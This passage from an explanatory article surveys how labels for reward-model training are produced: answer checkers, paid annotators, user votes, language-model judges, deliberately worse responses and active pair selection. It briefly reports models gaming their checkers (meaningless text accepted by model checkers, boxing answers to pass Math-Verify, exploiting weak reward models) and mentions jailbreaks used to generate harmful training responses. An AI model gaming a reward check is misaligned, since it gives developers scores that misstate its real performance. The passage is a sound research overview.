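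The main drawback of a model checker is that it produces more false positives. Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error for several combinations. The next table uses their precision and recall on Skywork-OR1 to show what would happen to preference pairs if 60% of the responses were correct and errors were independent.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Chosen response is wrong | "Rejected" response is correct | Pairs with at least one wrong label |
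|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 0.988 | 0.877 | 1.2% | 15.8% | 16.8% |
| Math-Verify, then DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.954 | 0.903 | 4.6% | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, then Ma and colleagues' checker | 0.980 | 0.976 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 5.5% |

The general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model recovers some correct responses that the first check rejected, but it also accepts enough wrong ones to cancel the benefit. The specialised checker reduces the share of bad pairs by two thirds. So a second checker is worth adding only if it is accurate on the kind of answers in the dataset.

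Replacing the rules entirely with a language model is riskier. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If 60% of responses are correct, about 13% of the pairs built with the rules would be ties mislabelled as preferences, meaning that both responses are correct but one is ranked above the other. With the language model, about 37% of pairs would be mislabelled ties, with both responses correct or both wrong, and nearly 6% would rank a wrong response above a correct one.

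Rules do much worse when answers are equations, sets or matrices. In March 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. Only Math-Verify accepted the answer in half of the cases, and only o3 did in the other half. Human annotators settled 168 of the cases, and o3 was right in 94%. Math-Verify had accepted 93 of these answers, and 88 of them were wrong, so its precision is not always close to perfect. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often either checker fails overall.

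Aggarwal and colleagues tried other checkers on the same cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, agreed with the annotators 92% of the time, and Ma and colleagues' specialised checker agreed 83% of the time. Huang and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite ranking, though the general-purpose model here is newer and larger than the one in the table. Builders need to test a checker on the type of answer they need it to check.

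A model in training can also learn to produce meaningless text that a checker, if it is itself a model, accepts as correct. This is less of a concern when all the responses are generated before any are checked.

### Does this evidence apply to reward models?

The experiments in the next table used the checker's verdict directly as the reward for a language model, without training a reward model on pairs. The table compares scores after training with a rule-based checker and with a checker that includes a language model. The tests differ between rows.

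| Source | Model trained | Test | Rule-based checker | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics tests | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Four mathematics tests | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, mostly simple answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics and science tests | 28.7 | 30.5 |
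| Aggarwal and colleagues, complex answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics and science tests | 16.3 | 31.8 |

The gain is about two or three points in every row but the last. Ma and colleagues' gain is surprisingly small, given that Math-Verify had missed most of the correct answers in their sample. Direct training seems to work despite many false negatives, as long as the checker still accepts enough correct answers. The choice of checker mattered far more with complex answers, where the model's score fell from 13.3 to 9.5 after training with Ma and colleagues' checker.

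In coding experiments, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that model checkers with high recall could still provide poor rewards. The experiments used one training run per checker, so they cannot separate the effects of false positives from those of false negatives.

The checkers' error rates carry over to reward models because the same check produces the labels, but the training gains may not carry over. A model trained directly against the checker can adapt to it. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to put their answers in a box so that Math-Verify would accept them, which removes the false negatives with little downside. A reward model cannot change the responses in its dataset, so it can only learn to prefer boxed answers, and it may then apply this preference to problems that have no reference answer.

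Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow training, while errors tied to a feature of the response can do lasting damage if the model learns to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi largely exclude reward models trained on preferences, but they mention one study of preference learning in which errors tied to particular features sometimes seriously weakened a method designed to withstand noise. False negatives caused by formatting are also tied to a feature of the response, so there is reason to expect them to harm a reward model. These experiments don't measure how much.

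One remedy is to drop the pairs on which an existing reward model disagrees with the label. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) does this for a set of test pairs from GSM8K. The reward model's scores for right and wrong responses overlapped substantially, so the researchers kept a pair only if the correct response scored at least 2 points higher. This filter would remove most mislabelled ties, but in training data it would also remove every pair that the reward model gets wrong. The model would then learn little from the remaining pairs, each with a push of 0.12 or less.

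## How can a single response be labelled on its own?

Developers often have only one response to judge, for example when deciding whether to show a chatbot's answer or whether an old conversation is good enough for training. Preference pairs are a poor guide here because they record which of two responses is better, but not whether either is acceptable.

In the earlier example of working out 15% of 80, one annotator might compare two correct responses and prefer the one with clearer steps. Another might compare two wrong responses and prefer one that makes a small slip and ends in 8.5 to one that gives 1,200 without any working. Reasonable scores out of 10 might be 9 and 8 for the correct responses, and 3 and 2 for the wrong ones.

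| | Two correct responses | Two wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 9 and 8 | 3 and 2 |
| Pair label | First is better | First is better |
| Bradley–Terry probability of that label | 73% | 73% |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Reward under DeepSeek-GRM's rule for pairs | +1 | +1 |
| Single-response labels | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

If a reward model swapped these scores, giving 3 and 2 to the correct responses and 9 and 8 to the wrong ones, the loss and the reward would stay the same, so only the single-response labels distinguish the two cases.

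Some uses of a reward model need only relative scores. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to one request, subtracts the group's average score from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 9 and 8 become +1 and −1, and so do scores of 3 and 2. A developer who uses a reward model only in this way can train it on pairs alone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system that uses a model trained only on pairs to score each response during reinforcement learning. But a developer who wants to block unsafe answers or filter a dataset needs a cut-off, which pairs don't supply.

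### Why these labels cost more

To label a response as free of errors, an annotator has to check all of it. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) did this for 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, which became the ReaLMistake benchmark. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours on the work, or about six minutes per response. A second annotator verified each label.

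Kamoi and colleagues also had to choose tasks whose responses could be marked objectively. Summaries were unsuitable, for example, because people disagree about which content is important enough to include. So the models had to write mathematics problems that met given requirements, check claims against evidence, or decide whether a factual question was answerable. The researchers still dropped 3.8% of the cases, some because the label was a matter of opinion.

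Hu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *CE-RM* that nearly all public preference data consists of pairs, because developers can generate pairs automatically, while reliable scores for single responses require careful human annotation.

Language models also find it hard to judge a response in isolation. When Kamoi and colleagues asked 12 models whether each response contained an error, a 2023 version of GPT-4 found only 6.8% of the errors in GPT-4's fact-checking answers, although every error it reported was real. Small changes to the prompt affected how readily the models reported errors. Listing the option "error" before "no error" raised the share of errors found by an average of 16% with one wording of the question and 27% with another. Those models are old, but the difficulty is general, because judging a single response requires a standard as well as the ability to recognise quality.

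### DeepSeek-GRM's labels: 1 or 0

Liu and colleagues labelled responses 1 or 0 only when the question was verifiable. The answer check that produces mathematics pairs has already marked every response right or wrong, so these labels take almost no extra work.

Single-response labelling also uses problems that pairing discards. In He and colleagues' test, over half of the problems gave no pairs, because the model solved them either every time or never, but each could still give 16 single-response labels. But when the reference answer is wrong and no response matches it, pairing discards the problem, while single-response labelling keeps it and marks every correct response 0.

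The labels need to be balanced, too. If 80% of them were 1, a model that always answered 1 would earn an average reward of +0.6 without learning to check anything.

Restricting the labels to verifiable questions makes sense because open-ended tasks have no obvious cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Users might disagree, for example, about whether the clumsy but friendly note about the barking dog is acceptable. But with this restriction, the labels teach the model only about correctness, and it has to learn about other aspects of quality from the pairs.

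In DeepSeek-GRM's single-response training prompt, a score of 1 means that the response is correct, but on the model's usual scale of 1 to 10, it means that the response does not meet the criteria at all. The model has to learn both meanings and rely on the prompt to tell which one applies.

When there are several responses, Liu and colleagues' training rule checks only which one gets the highest score, so it doesn't test whether a response scored 9 is good. The 0/1 labels do test an absolute judgement, but on a separate scale, and whether that skill carries over to the model's 1–10 scores would have to be tested. Liu and colleagues could have tied the 1–10 scores to a fixed standard by putting both kinds of label on one scale, for instance by counting any score of 6 or more as "correct", though the choice of 6 would be arbitrary.

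### Results on ReaLMistake

ReaLMistake provides a test of this because Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-GRM score each of its single responses from 1 to 10, not 0 or 1. To see how ROC-AUC works, suppose two sound responses score 8 and 6, and three faulty ones score 7, 6 and 3. The sound response scores higher in four of the six possible sound-faulty pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the ROC-AUC is 4.5 / 6, or 75%.

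Most of these comparisons are between answers to different requests, which makes the test harder than choosing between two answers to the same request. The test is more lenient in another way, because it doesn't require a cut-off. A model that scored every faulty response 8 and every sound one 9 would get 100%, but a developer who accepted everything above 6 would accept all the faulty responses.

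| Model | Single-response labels in its reward model training | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | – | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | Yes | 64.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | – | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (scalar) | No | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | – | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Yes | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | – | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 8 critiques added up | Yes | 74.4 |

DeepSeek-GRM-27B beat Gemma-2-27B-it, Google's chat version of the same base model, by 6.4 points. It also beat DeepSeek-V2.5, the larger model that generated its training critiques. With eight critiques per response, it matched GPT-4o.

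No experiment isolates the effect of the 0/1 labels. The scalar model had no such labels and scored 2.9 points lower than DeepSeek-GRM-27B, but it also wrote no critiques, so the gap combines the effects of data and design. Some of the gap may also be due to chance. About 650 of the 900 responses contain errors, and for a sample of that size a ROC-AUC of 72 has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

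Liu and colleagues also trained a generative model on the same base as DeepSeek-GRM to name the better response without scoring either. It averaged 67.8 on the four main benchmarks, compared with 69.9 for DeepSeek-GRM, and they suggest its lack of single-response training as a potential reason. But the two models also differed in output format, and those benchmarks don't ask for judgements of single responses. A convincing test would repeat the DeepSeek-GRM recipe without the 0/1 items and run both versions on ReaLMistake.

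The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how scores compare across requests, so the scalar model could have done no better than chance. Its result of 69.3 shows that training on pairs can still produce scores that carry over from one request to another. This is likely because the model learns general signs of quality, and learning a separate offset for each request would not reduce the loss.

Scalar models can also learn directly from single-response labels, with a different loss. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar helper model to predict whether a critique from DeepSeek-GRM reached the right verdict. They used binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label, which needs only one item at a time. When they used the helper to select the better half of 32 critiques, DeepSeek-GRM's average on the four main benchmarks rose from 71.0 to 72.8. 0/1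 labels therefore worked well for judging critiques, which gives some reason to try them on responses.

### Ratings and safety guidelines

Open-ended responses are traditionally labelled by people, who rate each one on a fixed scale. Nvidia collected ratings of this kind for its HelpSteer2 dataset in 2024, before adding direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference. Ratings distinguish a pair of responses scored 9 and 8 from a pair scored 3 and 2, provided that annotators use the scale in the same way.

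Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with pairs for image generation in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. They trained one reward model on pairs and another on human ratings from 1 to 5. The rating model assigns a probability to each of the five scores and outputs the weighted average, so 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 5 gives 4.4. Its training loss is the squared difference between this average and the human rating. The researchers then used each reward model to train an image generator, preferred the images from the rating version, and adopted ratings for the whole system. However, the published evidence is a handful of example images, and the two groups of annotators followed different instructions. People comparing pairs had to put faithfulness to the prompt first, while the raters scored only visual quality and realism.

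A single response can also be labelled against written guidelines. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safety reward model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response marked "safe" or "unsafe" under the guidelines. The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. During reinforcement learning, each general request belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching model scored the response. The safety model scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, because harmful content can appear in either.

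Single-response labels are well suited to safety. If two responses both give instructions for making a weapon, the vaguer one might be labelled "chosen" in a preference pair, but a developer wants to reject both. Labellers can instead check each response against safety guidelines, much as a mathematical answer is checked against a reference answer, although people will disagree more often about whether a response breaks a guideline than about whether an answer matches the reference.

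### Learning separate scores from pairs

Several groups have tried to get single-response scores without single-response labels. They train a generative model to score each response separately, then use preference pairs to check the scores.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 22,000 synthetic pairs to train a model called Pointwise-J1 to score single responses. Training splits each pair into two inputs, so the model reasons about each response and scores it from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. The model gets a reward of 1 if the chosen response has the higher score.

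Whitehouse and colleagues compared Pointwise-J1, which scores each response separately, with Pairwise-J1, which reads both responses together and names the better one. A pairwise judge may change its verdict when the responses swap places, so they counted it as right only if it was right in both orders. Separate scores don't depend on the order, but they can tie. In the last column below, Pointwise-J1 gets half credit for each tie, which is the average result of breaking ties at random.

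| Model size and test | Pairwise, average of single orders | Pairwise, right in both orders | Pointwise, right | Pointwise, tied | Pointwise, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | 58.8 | 39.1 | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | 72.6 | 61.2 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 57.3 | 42.0 | 57.7 | 8.0 | 61.7 |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 70.8 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 16.6 | 68.3 |

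Pointwise-J1 looks far better than the 8B pairwise judge on the strict measure, and about equal to it on PPE Correctness when ties count as half. Scoring responses separately therefore seems to lose little accuracy, and it prevents the order of the responses from affecting the result. It also takes less computation, since 16 responses need only 16 judgements, while comparing every pair needs 120.

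In January 2026, Hu and colleagues refined the idea in CE-RM, a 4-billion-parameter model. CE-RM writes its criteria before it reads any response, so it judges every response to a request by the same standard. It then scores each response from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In training, the model writes four sets of criteria for each request and uses each set to evaluate the chosen and rejected responses twice each.

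The pair label becomes a reward through a count of wins. Suppose that, under one set of criteria, the chosen response scores 8 and 6, and the rejected response scores 6.5 and 5:

| Output | Comparison | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, score 8 | Above both rejected scores | 1 |
| Chosen response, score 6 | Above one of two | 0.5 |
| Rejected response, score 6.5 | Below one of two | 0.5 |
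| Rejected response, score 5 | Below both chosen scores | 1 |
| The set of criteria | Right order in three of four comparisons | 0.75 |

Pointwise-J1's rule would give the scores 6 and 6.5 a joint reward of 0, without showing which score was off. CE-RM's rule gives partial credit to each evaluation and also rewards criteria that lead to correct rankings. Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples from the larger Qwen3-Max, which raised its average on three benchmarks from 72.8 to 76.5. Reinforcement learning with these rewards then raised the average to 81.1. They also selected their training pairs carefully, so the reward rule may not explain the whole gain.

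*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) independently tested a nearly identical win count. Another version replaces each win or loss with the Bradley–Terry probability of winning, so a score of 8 against 5 earns more than 6 against 5. This reward depends on the gap between the scores, but not on their level.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that generative models are better at ranking responses than at scoring them. To judge a single response, they compare it with a few reference responses and turn the results into a reward. Language models trained with these rewards did better than models rewarded with the judge's probability of preferring a response (41.3% against 35.8% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2). This isn't evidence against Pointwise-J1 or CE-RM, whose scores come from written judgements rather than such probabilities. However, a response can rank above the references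 without being acceptable if the references are weak.

All of these methods learn from pairs, which don't determine the overall level of the scores. That level comes from the prompt and from whatever the base model already associates with a 7 or a 9. Hu and colleagues propose adding a small number of responses with reliable human scores to set the level, while still taking most of the training data from pairs.

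## Who or what labels a pair when there is no right answer?

No program can check which of two notes about a barking dog is better. A person or a language model has to judge them, or the dataset's builder has to arrange in advance for one to be worse. Every pair looks the same in the finished dataset, even though a specialist's verdict, a website visitor's vote and a language model's score measure different things and are prone to different errors.

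### Paid annotators

Paid specialists labeled the pairs in Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, and code went to people with software engineering experience. The requests came from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and ShareGPT, and two models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Three to five annotators then independently compared the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so they couldn't declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. They justified each choice in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not use a language model.

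Nvidia dropped a pair if anyone had marked it invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores that agreed most, dropped the pair if these differed by more than 2 points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number.

Suppose five annotators compare the polite note about the dog with a longer one that also offers to take the dog for walks. Their scores are −2, −1, −1, 2 and 2, which average 0, a tie. But the three closest scores, −2, −1 and −1, average −1.33, so the polite note is labeled slightly better. The label doesn't reflect the two annotators who clearly preferred the longer note. With only three annotators and scores of −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to 0. Nvidia releases such ties but doesn't train reward models on them.

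This procedure partly explains the dataset's high agreement. Its weighted Cohen's kappa is 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure was calculated only on the scores kept after filtering, so it overstates how much two people agree about an open-ended request.

The labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. For code, Nvidia asked them to consider whether the program had enough comments and followed established coding styles. A reward model trained on these labels may give a lower score to code without comments, even when the user wanted only the code. The company that supplies the annotators may also matter. Scale AI's annotators mostly chose "better" over "slightly better", while Translated's annotators, who handled languages other than English, expressed weaker preferences. Nvidia suggests that the two companies may train people differently,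 or that the multilingual requests were easier.

Position had little effect. If annotators favoured whichever response came first, the average score would be well below zero, but it is −0.003. For code it is −0.128, which is too large to be chance in 8,857 pairs but tiny on a scale from −3 to 3. Stronger models may have appeared first slightly more often.

The main drawback is the labour. The dataset's 40,476 pairs required at least 121,000 judgements from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries. The responses also date quickly. They came from models that were popular in August 2024, whose mistakes may differ from those a reward model has to catch today.

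### Votes from users

Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects preferences from its visitors. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one. The person who asked the question is also the judge, so the vote can reflect what that person wanted, which a hired annotator would have to guess. Collecting votes this way also costs a dataset builder very little. But visitors follow no guidelines, and nobody else checks the vote. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject may not notice a false statement, and a long, well-formatted answer can easily look more competent.

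Even strong models often disagree with these votes. In a comparison by Whitehouse and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.6% on RewardBench but picked the visitor's choice 68.0% of the time on PPE Preference, which consists of Arena votes. Some of the gap must come from personal taste and hasty votes, and some from things that users value and the model misses, but the two scores don't show how much comes from each.

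In December 2025, Nvidia combined both kinds of human label to train the reward model for its chatbot Nemotron 3 Nano. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the training data included HelpSteer3, a subset of about 140,000 Arena votes that Nvidia could use commercially, and a synthetic set of safety pairs. The reward model is generative and built on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. It reads a conversation and two responses, reasons about them, then scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. Every pair appears in training in both orders, so the model can't do well by favouring the first or second response.

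For its successor in June 2026, Nvidia enlarged both the reward model and the training data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that more capable chatbots increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models. The new reward model starts from the 550-billion-parameter Ultra model. The account of its training doesn't name the preference datasets, so it is unclear whether they still include the Arena votes. A developer can now supply principles, such as "keep it brief", and the model compares the responses on each one before giving an overall verdict. Without principles, it judges general helpfulness. This partly addresses a weakness of all preference labels, which is that "better" depends on what the reader wants.

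### Another language model

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) popularised using a language model as the annotator. The team collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, responded to each one. GPT-4 then read all four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. The prompt described what each score meant.

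The next table shows how such ratings could become pairs, with invented scores for four responses to the request for a note to the neighbour.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A polite note | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| A polite note that cites an invented noise law | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 |
| "Control your dog or I'm calling the police" | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.50 |
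| General advice about barking, but no note | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3.50 |

Four responses make six pairs, but the last two responses tie, which leaves five. In one of these, the note with the invented law beats the threat by only 0.25, and the order would reverse if truthfulness counted for more. A plain average weights the four aspects equally, which nothing in the request justifies.

Rating the aspects separately seemed to help. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and other public data, it agreed with human labels 71.0% of the time on average across four older datasets, compared with 69.9% when a single overall rating replaced the four aspect ratings. But GPT-4 saw the responses side by side when it rated the aspects and one at a time when it gave the overall ratings, which may explain some of the difference.

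The same experiments roughly test whether GPT-4's labels can replace human ones. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone reached 66.8%. Adding three datasets of human preferences raised this to 71.0%, but three of the four tests come from those same datasets. On the fourth, which compares answers to factual questions, the added human labels made almost no difference (65.1% and 65.2%).

A model that labels pairs can also bias the labels towards its own preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, and GPT-4 was one of the 17 models whose responses it rated for Cui and colleagues. To reduce the related risk that a reward model learns to recognise the stronger models' style, they included several sizes from the same model family, which write in a similar way but differ in quality. This makes style a poorer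 guide to the label, but it doesn't stop GPT-4 from favouring a style. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of data that its models have labelled.

*DeepSeek-R1* later added safeguards when it used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to label pairs for its helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order each time. The developers averaged the four results and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. They also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses across the dataset. This produced 66,000 pairs, none from reasoning problems.

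Averaging four judgements halves the random error if the errors are independent, and the cut-off removes close calls. Random ordering, however, doesn't always cancel the judge's bias towards the response it reads first. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the judge scores whichever it reads first 1.5 points higher. If a coin toss decides each order, the same response comes first all four times in one case out of eight. The average difference is then 1.5, and the pair enters the dataset with a meaningless label. In every other case the average difference is 0.75 or 0, and the cut-off removes the pair. Putting each response first exactly twice would always cancel this bias, without requiring more judgements.

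Repetition also can't correct a preference that the judge shows in every run. If DeepSeek-V3 favours responses with a confident tone, it does so all four times, and such pairs may even be more likely to pass the cut-off because the verdicts are consistent. The length rule guards against one known preference of this kind, but only across the dataset as a whole, so longer responses could still win most pairs in one topic and lose most in another.

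*Reward Reasoning Model* used a simpler procedure. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote two answers to each of 80,000 requests from the prompt collection of Tülu 3, an open language model, and GPT-4o chose the better one. Since both answers come from the same small model, GPT-4o never judges its own work, and the reward model can't use the writer's identity as a shortcut. But two answers from one weak model may have similar faults, so many of the labels must rest on small differences between mediocre answers, while the reward model later has to judge much better ones. These pairs made up only an eighth of the larger reward model's training samples.

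### Responses designed to be worse

A builder can avoid judging by producing one response that ought to be worse. The safety pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano work this way. For a harmful request, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is harmful. The developers got the harmful text by adding a jailbreak (wording that gets round a model's safety training) or by asking directly and using a classifier to pick out the harmful outputs. For a harmless request, the chosen response is an ordinary answer and the rejected one is a needless refusal that they prompted a model to write. The dataset needs both kinds of pair because, with only the first, a reward model could get every pair right by preferring refusals.

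For general requests, it is harder to make a response worse in a useful way. If a developer simply asks a model for a bad answer, the result may be so obviously bad that a reward model learns little from it. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, found a way to get a well-written response that is still wrong for the request:

1. A model answers the original request as usual. This becomes the chosen response.
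2. The model sees the request and that answer, and writes a new request that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical".
3. It answers the new request as well as it can. This becomes the rejected response to the original one.

For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues used about 17,000 pairs of this kind, based on requests from WildChat. They added 5,000 pairs from the MATH problems, in which the rejected response reaches a wrong final answer. No person labelled any of the 22,000 pairs. Each pair appears with its responses in both orders within the same training batch.

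Here are two invented examples of the altered-request method:

| Original request | Altered request | Response to the altered request (labelled "rejected") |
|---|---|---|
| Write a short note asking my neighbour to keep the dog quiet at night. | Write a short note asking my neighbour to turn the music down at night. | "Hello! Your music has been loud past midnight this week. Could you turn it down by eleven?" |
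| Give me some tips for sleeping better. | Give me some tips for falling asleep faster. | Keep a regular bedtime, avoid coffee after lunch, and make the bedroom cool and dark. |

The first label is clearly right, because the note complains about music when the user has a problem with a dog. A judge couldn't detect this from tone or grammar alone, since the note is polite and fluent. The second is doubtful, because those tips suit the original request just as well. If the ordinary answer was vague, the "rejected" response may even be the better one.

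### Is the response to the altered request really worse?

The method assumes that the change to the request matters and that the ordinary answer is good, but neither is certain. The change can be too small, as with the sleeping tips. The ordinary answer can also be wrong, especially since Wang and colleagues chose requests that needed reasoning because they expected them to be hard. The method then labels a wrong answer to the original request as better than a good answer to the changed one, so the pair is a weak example of a preference.

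Wang and colleagues filtered the pairs by having their judge model evaluate each one up to 15 times and keeping it if at least one verdict matched the intended label. If the two responses are equally good and the judge picks at random, the chance that all 15 verdicts go against the label is about 1 in 33,000, so practically every such pair survives. Even if the judge prefers the "rejected" response 90% of the time, 79% of the pairs survive, and the model then trains on the one judgement that favoured the wrong response.

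Requiring at least 8 matches would remove nearly all the pairs where the judge strongly prefers the "rejected" response, and half the pairs where it picks at random. It would also remove correctly labelled pairs that the judge usually gets wrong, which are the most useful for training it.

The strongest evidence that most labels are right is that training on them improves the model. Wang and colleagues raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's RewardBench score from 75.4 to 88.3 with five rounds of training on synthetic pairs, which couldn't have happened if the labels had been mostly noise. With the same procedure and human labels from HelpSteer2, the model scored higher than with synthetic pairs after the first round (85.6 against 83.9) but slightly lower after the fourth (87.0 against 87.7).

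However, about half of the improvement came in one category, Chat Hard, where the score rose from 58.9 to 84.2. That category includes pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which some rejected responses answer a slightly different instruction, and the model was trained on almost the same task. Most of the rest came in Safety, which rose from 69.2 to 91.5. The gains were smaller on other tests of human preference. Agreement with the human labels in HelpSteer2 rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and agreement on MT-Bench, a set of conversations judged by humans, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

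So these pairs seem especially good for teaching a judge to check whether a response does what the user asked, which is valuable but only part of what people mean by a better answer. When two notes to the neighbour both include the request to quiet the dog, the altered-request method offers little guidance on which has the better tone.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model directly for a bad response. One round of training on those pairs gave a RewardBench score of 80.7, compared with 83.8 for altered requests. Both scores were higher than the starting model's, and Chat Hard may again account for part of the gap. A more direct test of the assumption would be to show people a random sample of the pairs without the labels and count how often they prefer the "rejected" response.

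Constructed pairs need only a few model calls each, so a builder can easily make new ones when better models appear. They carry a particular risk because the two responses come from different prompts. If answers to altered requests tend to be shorter or to open in a certain way, a reward model can learn to identify them without using the request. Showing each pair in both orders does not remove this risk.

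### Which two responses are worth labelling?

DeepSeek's developers collected four judgements of a pair before they knew whether the gap was large enough to keep it. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict which pair will be informative before labelling it. They have 30 open models answer each request. A small reward model estimates a score for every response and how uncertain that score is. A selection rule picks two responses, and a large language model labels the pair by rating both on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The reward model then trains on the new labels and makes better estimates for the next batch.

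One of their selection rules, DeltaUCB, looks for the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible. Each response has an upper bound (its estimated score plus a multiple of the uncertainty) and a lower bound (the score minus the same amount). The rule picks the two responses for which the upper bound of one exceeds the lower bound of the other by the most. In this invented example, the multiple is 1:

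| Response | Estimated score | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

A and C have the largest estimated gap, at 3.0. But DeltaUCB picks B and D, because their gap could be as large as 4.0 − (−1.0) = 5.0. The two responses probably differ a lot in quality, and the reward model's estimates for both are uncertain, so the label adds new information. A second rule, DRTS, serves the same aim with some randomness. It samples plausible scores from the model's estimates and pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.

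Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from the same requests. They trained a new reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. They also fine-tuned a chat model on each dataset without using a reward model. The starting model scored 29.0 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 50.6 on the four chat model tests.

| How the two responses are chosen | Responses judged per request | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Chat model, average of four tests |
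|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 56.8 | 55.2 |
| Best of four random responses, plus one of the others | 4 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B always beats Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 39.0 | 64.3 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| Two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 51.4 | 52.9 |
| DRTS | 2 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
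| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, DeltaUCB clearly beats random choice, and it also scores slightly higher than the rule that requires judging all 30 responses.

DTS, which looks for the best responses, did worse than choosing at random. It tends to pair two strong answers, so the label depends on small differences that the judge may get wrong. Pairs with a wide gap in quality have a different drawback. In a Bradley–Terry model, they stop affecting training once the model ranks them confidently. These results suggest that reliable labels matter more than this drawback, at least when the judge is a language model.

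The rule of always preferring the larger Qwen model's response needs no judge. It produced the best chat model but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since every pair compares the same two models. A reward model can fit such data by learning to recognise the larger model's writing style, which helps little when it compares responses from other models. Someone who judges a preference dataset only by the chat model it produces could therefore choose the worst one for training a reward model.

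Active selection also saves less data for reward models than for chat models. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to train a better chat model than 60,000 randomly chosen pairs, but reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results of training on the full dataset built without active selection. On requests from Skywork's preference collection, whose makers selected the pairs specifically for reward models, the original pairs remained better than any selected with the new rules.

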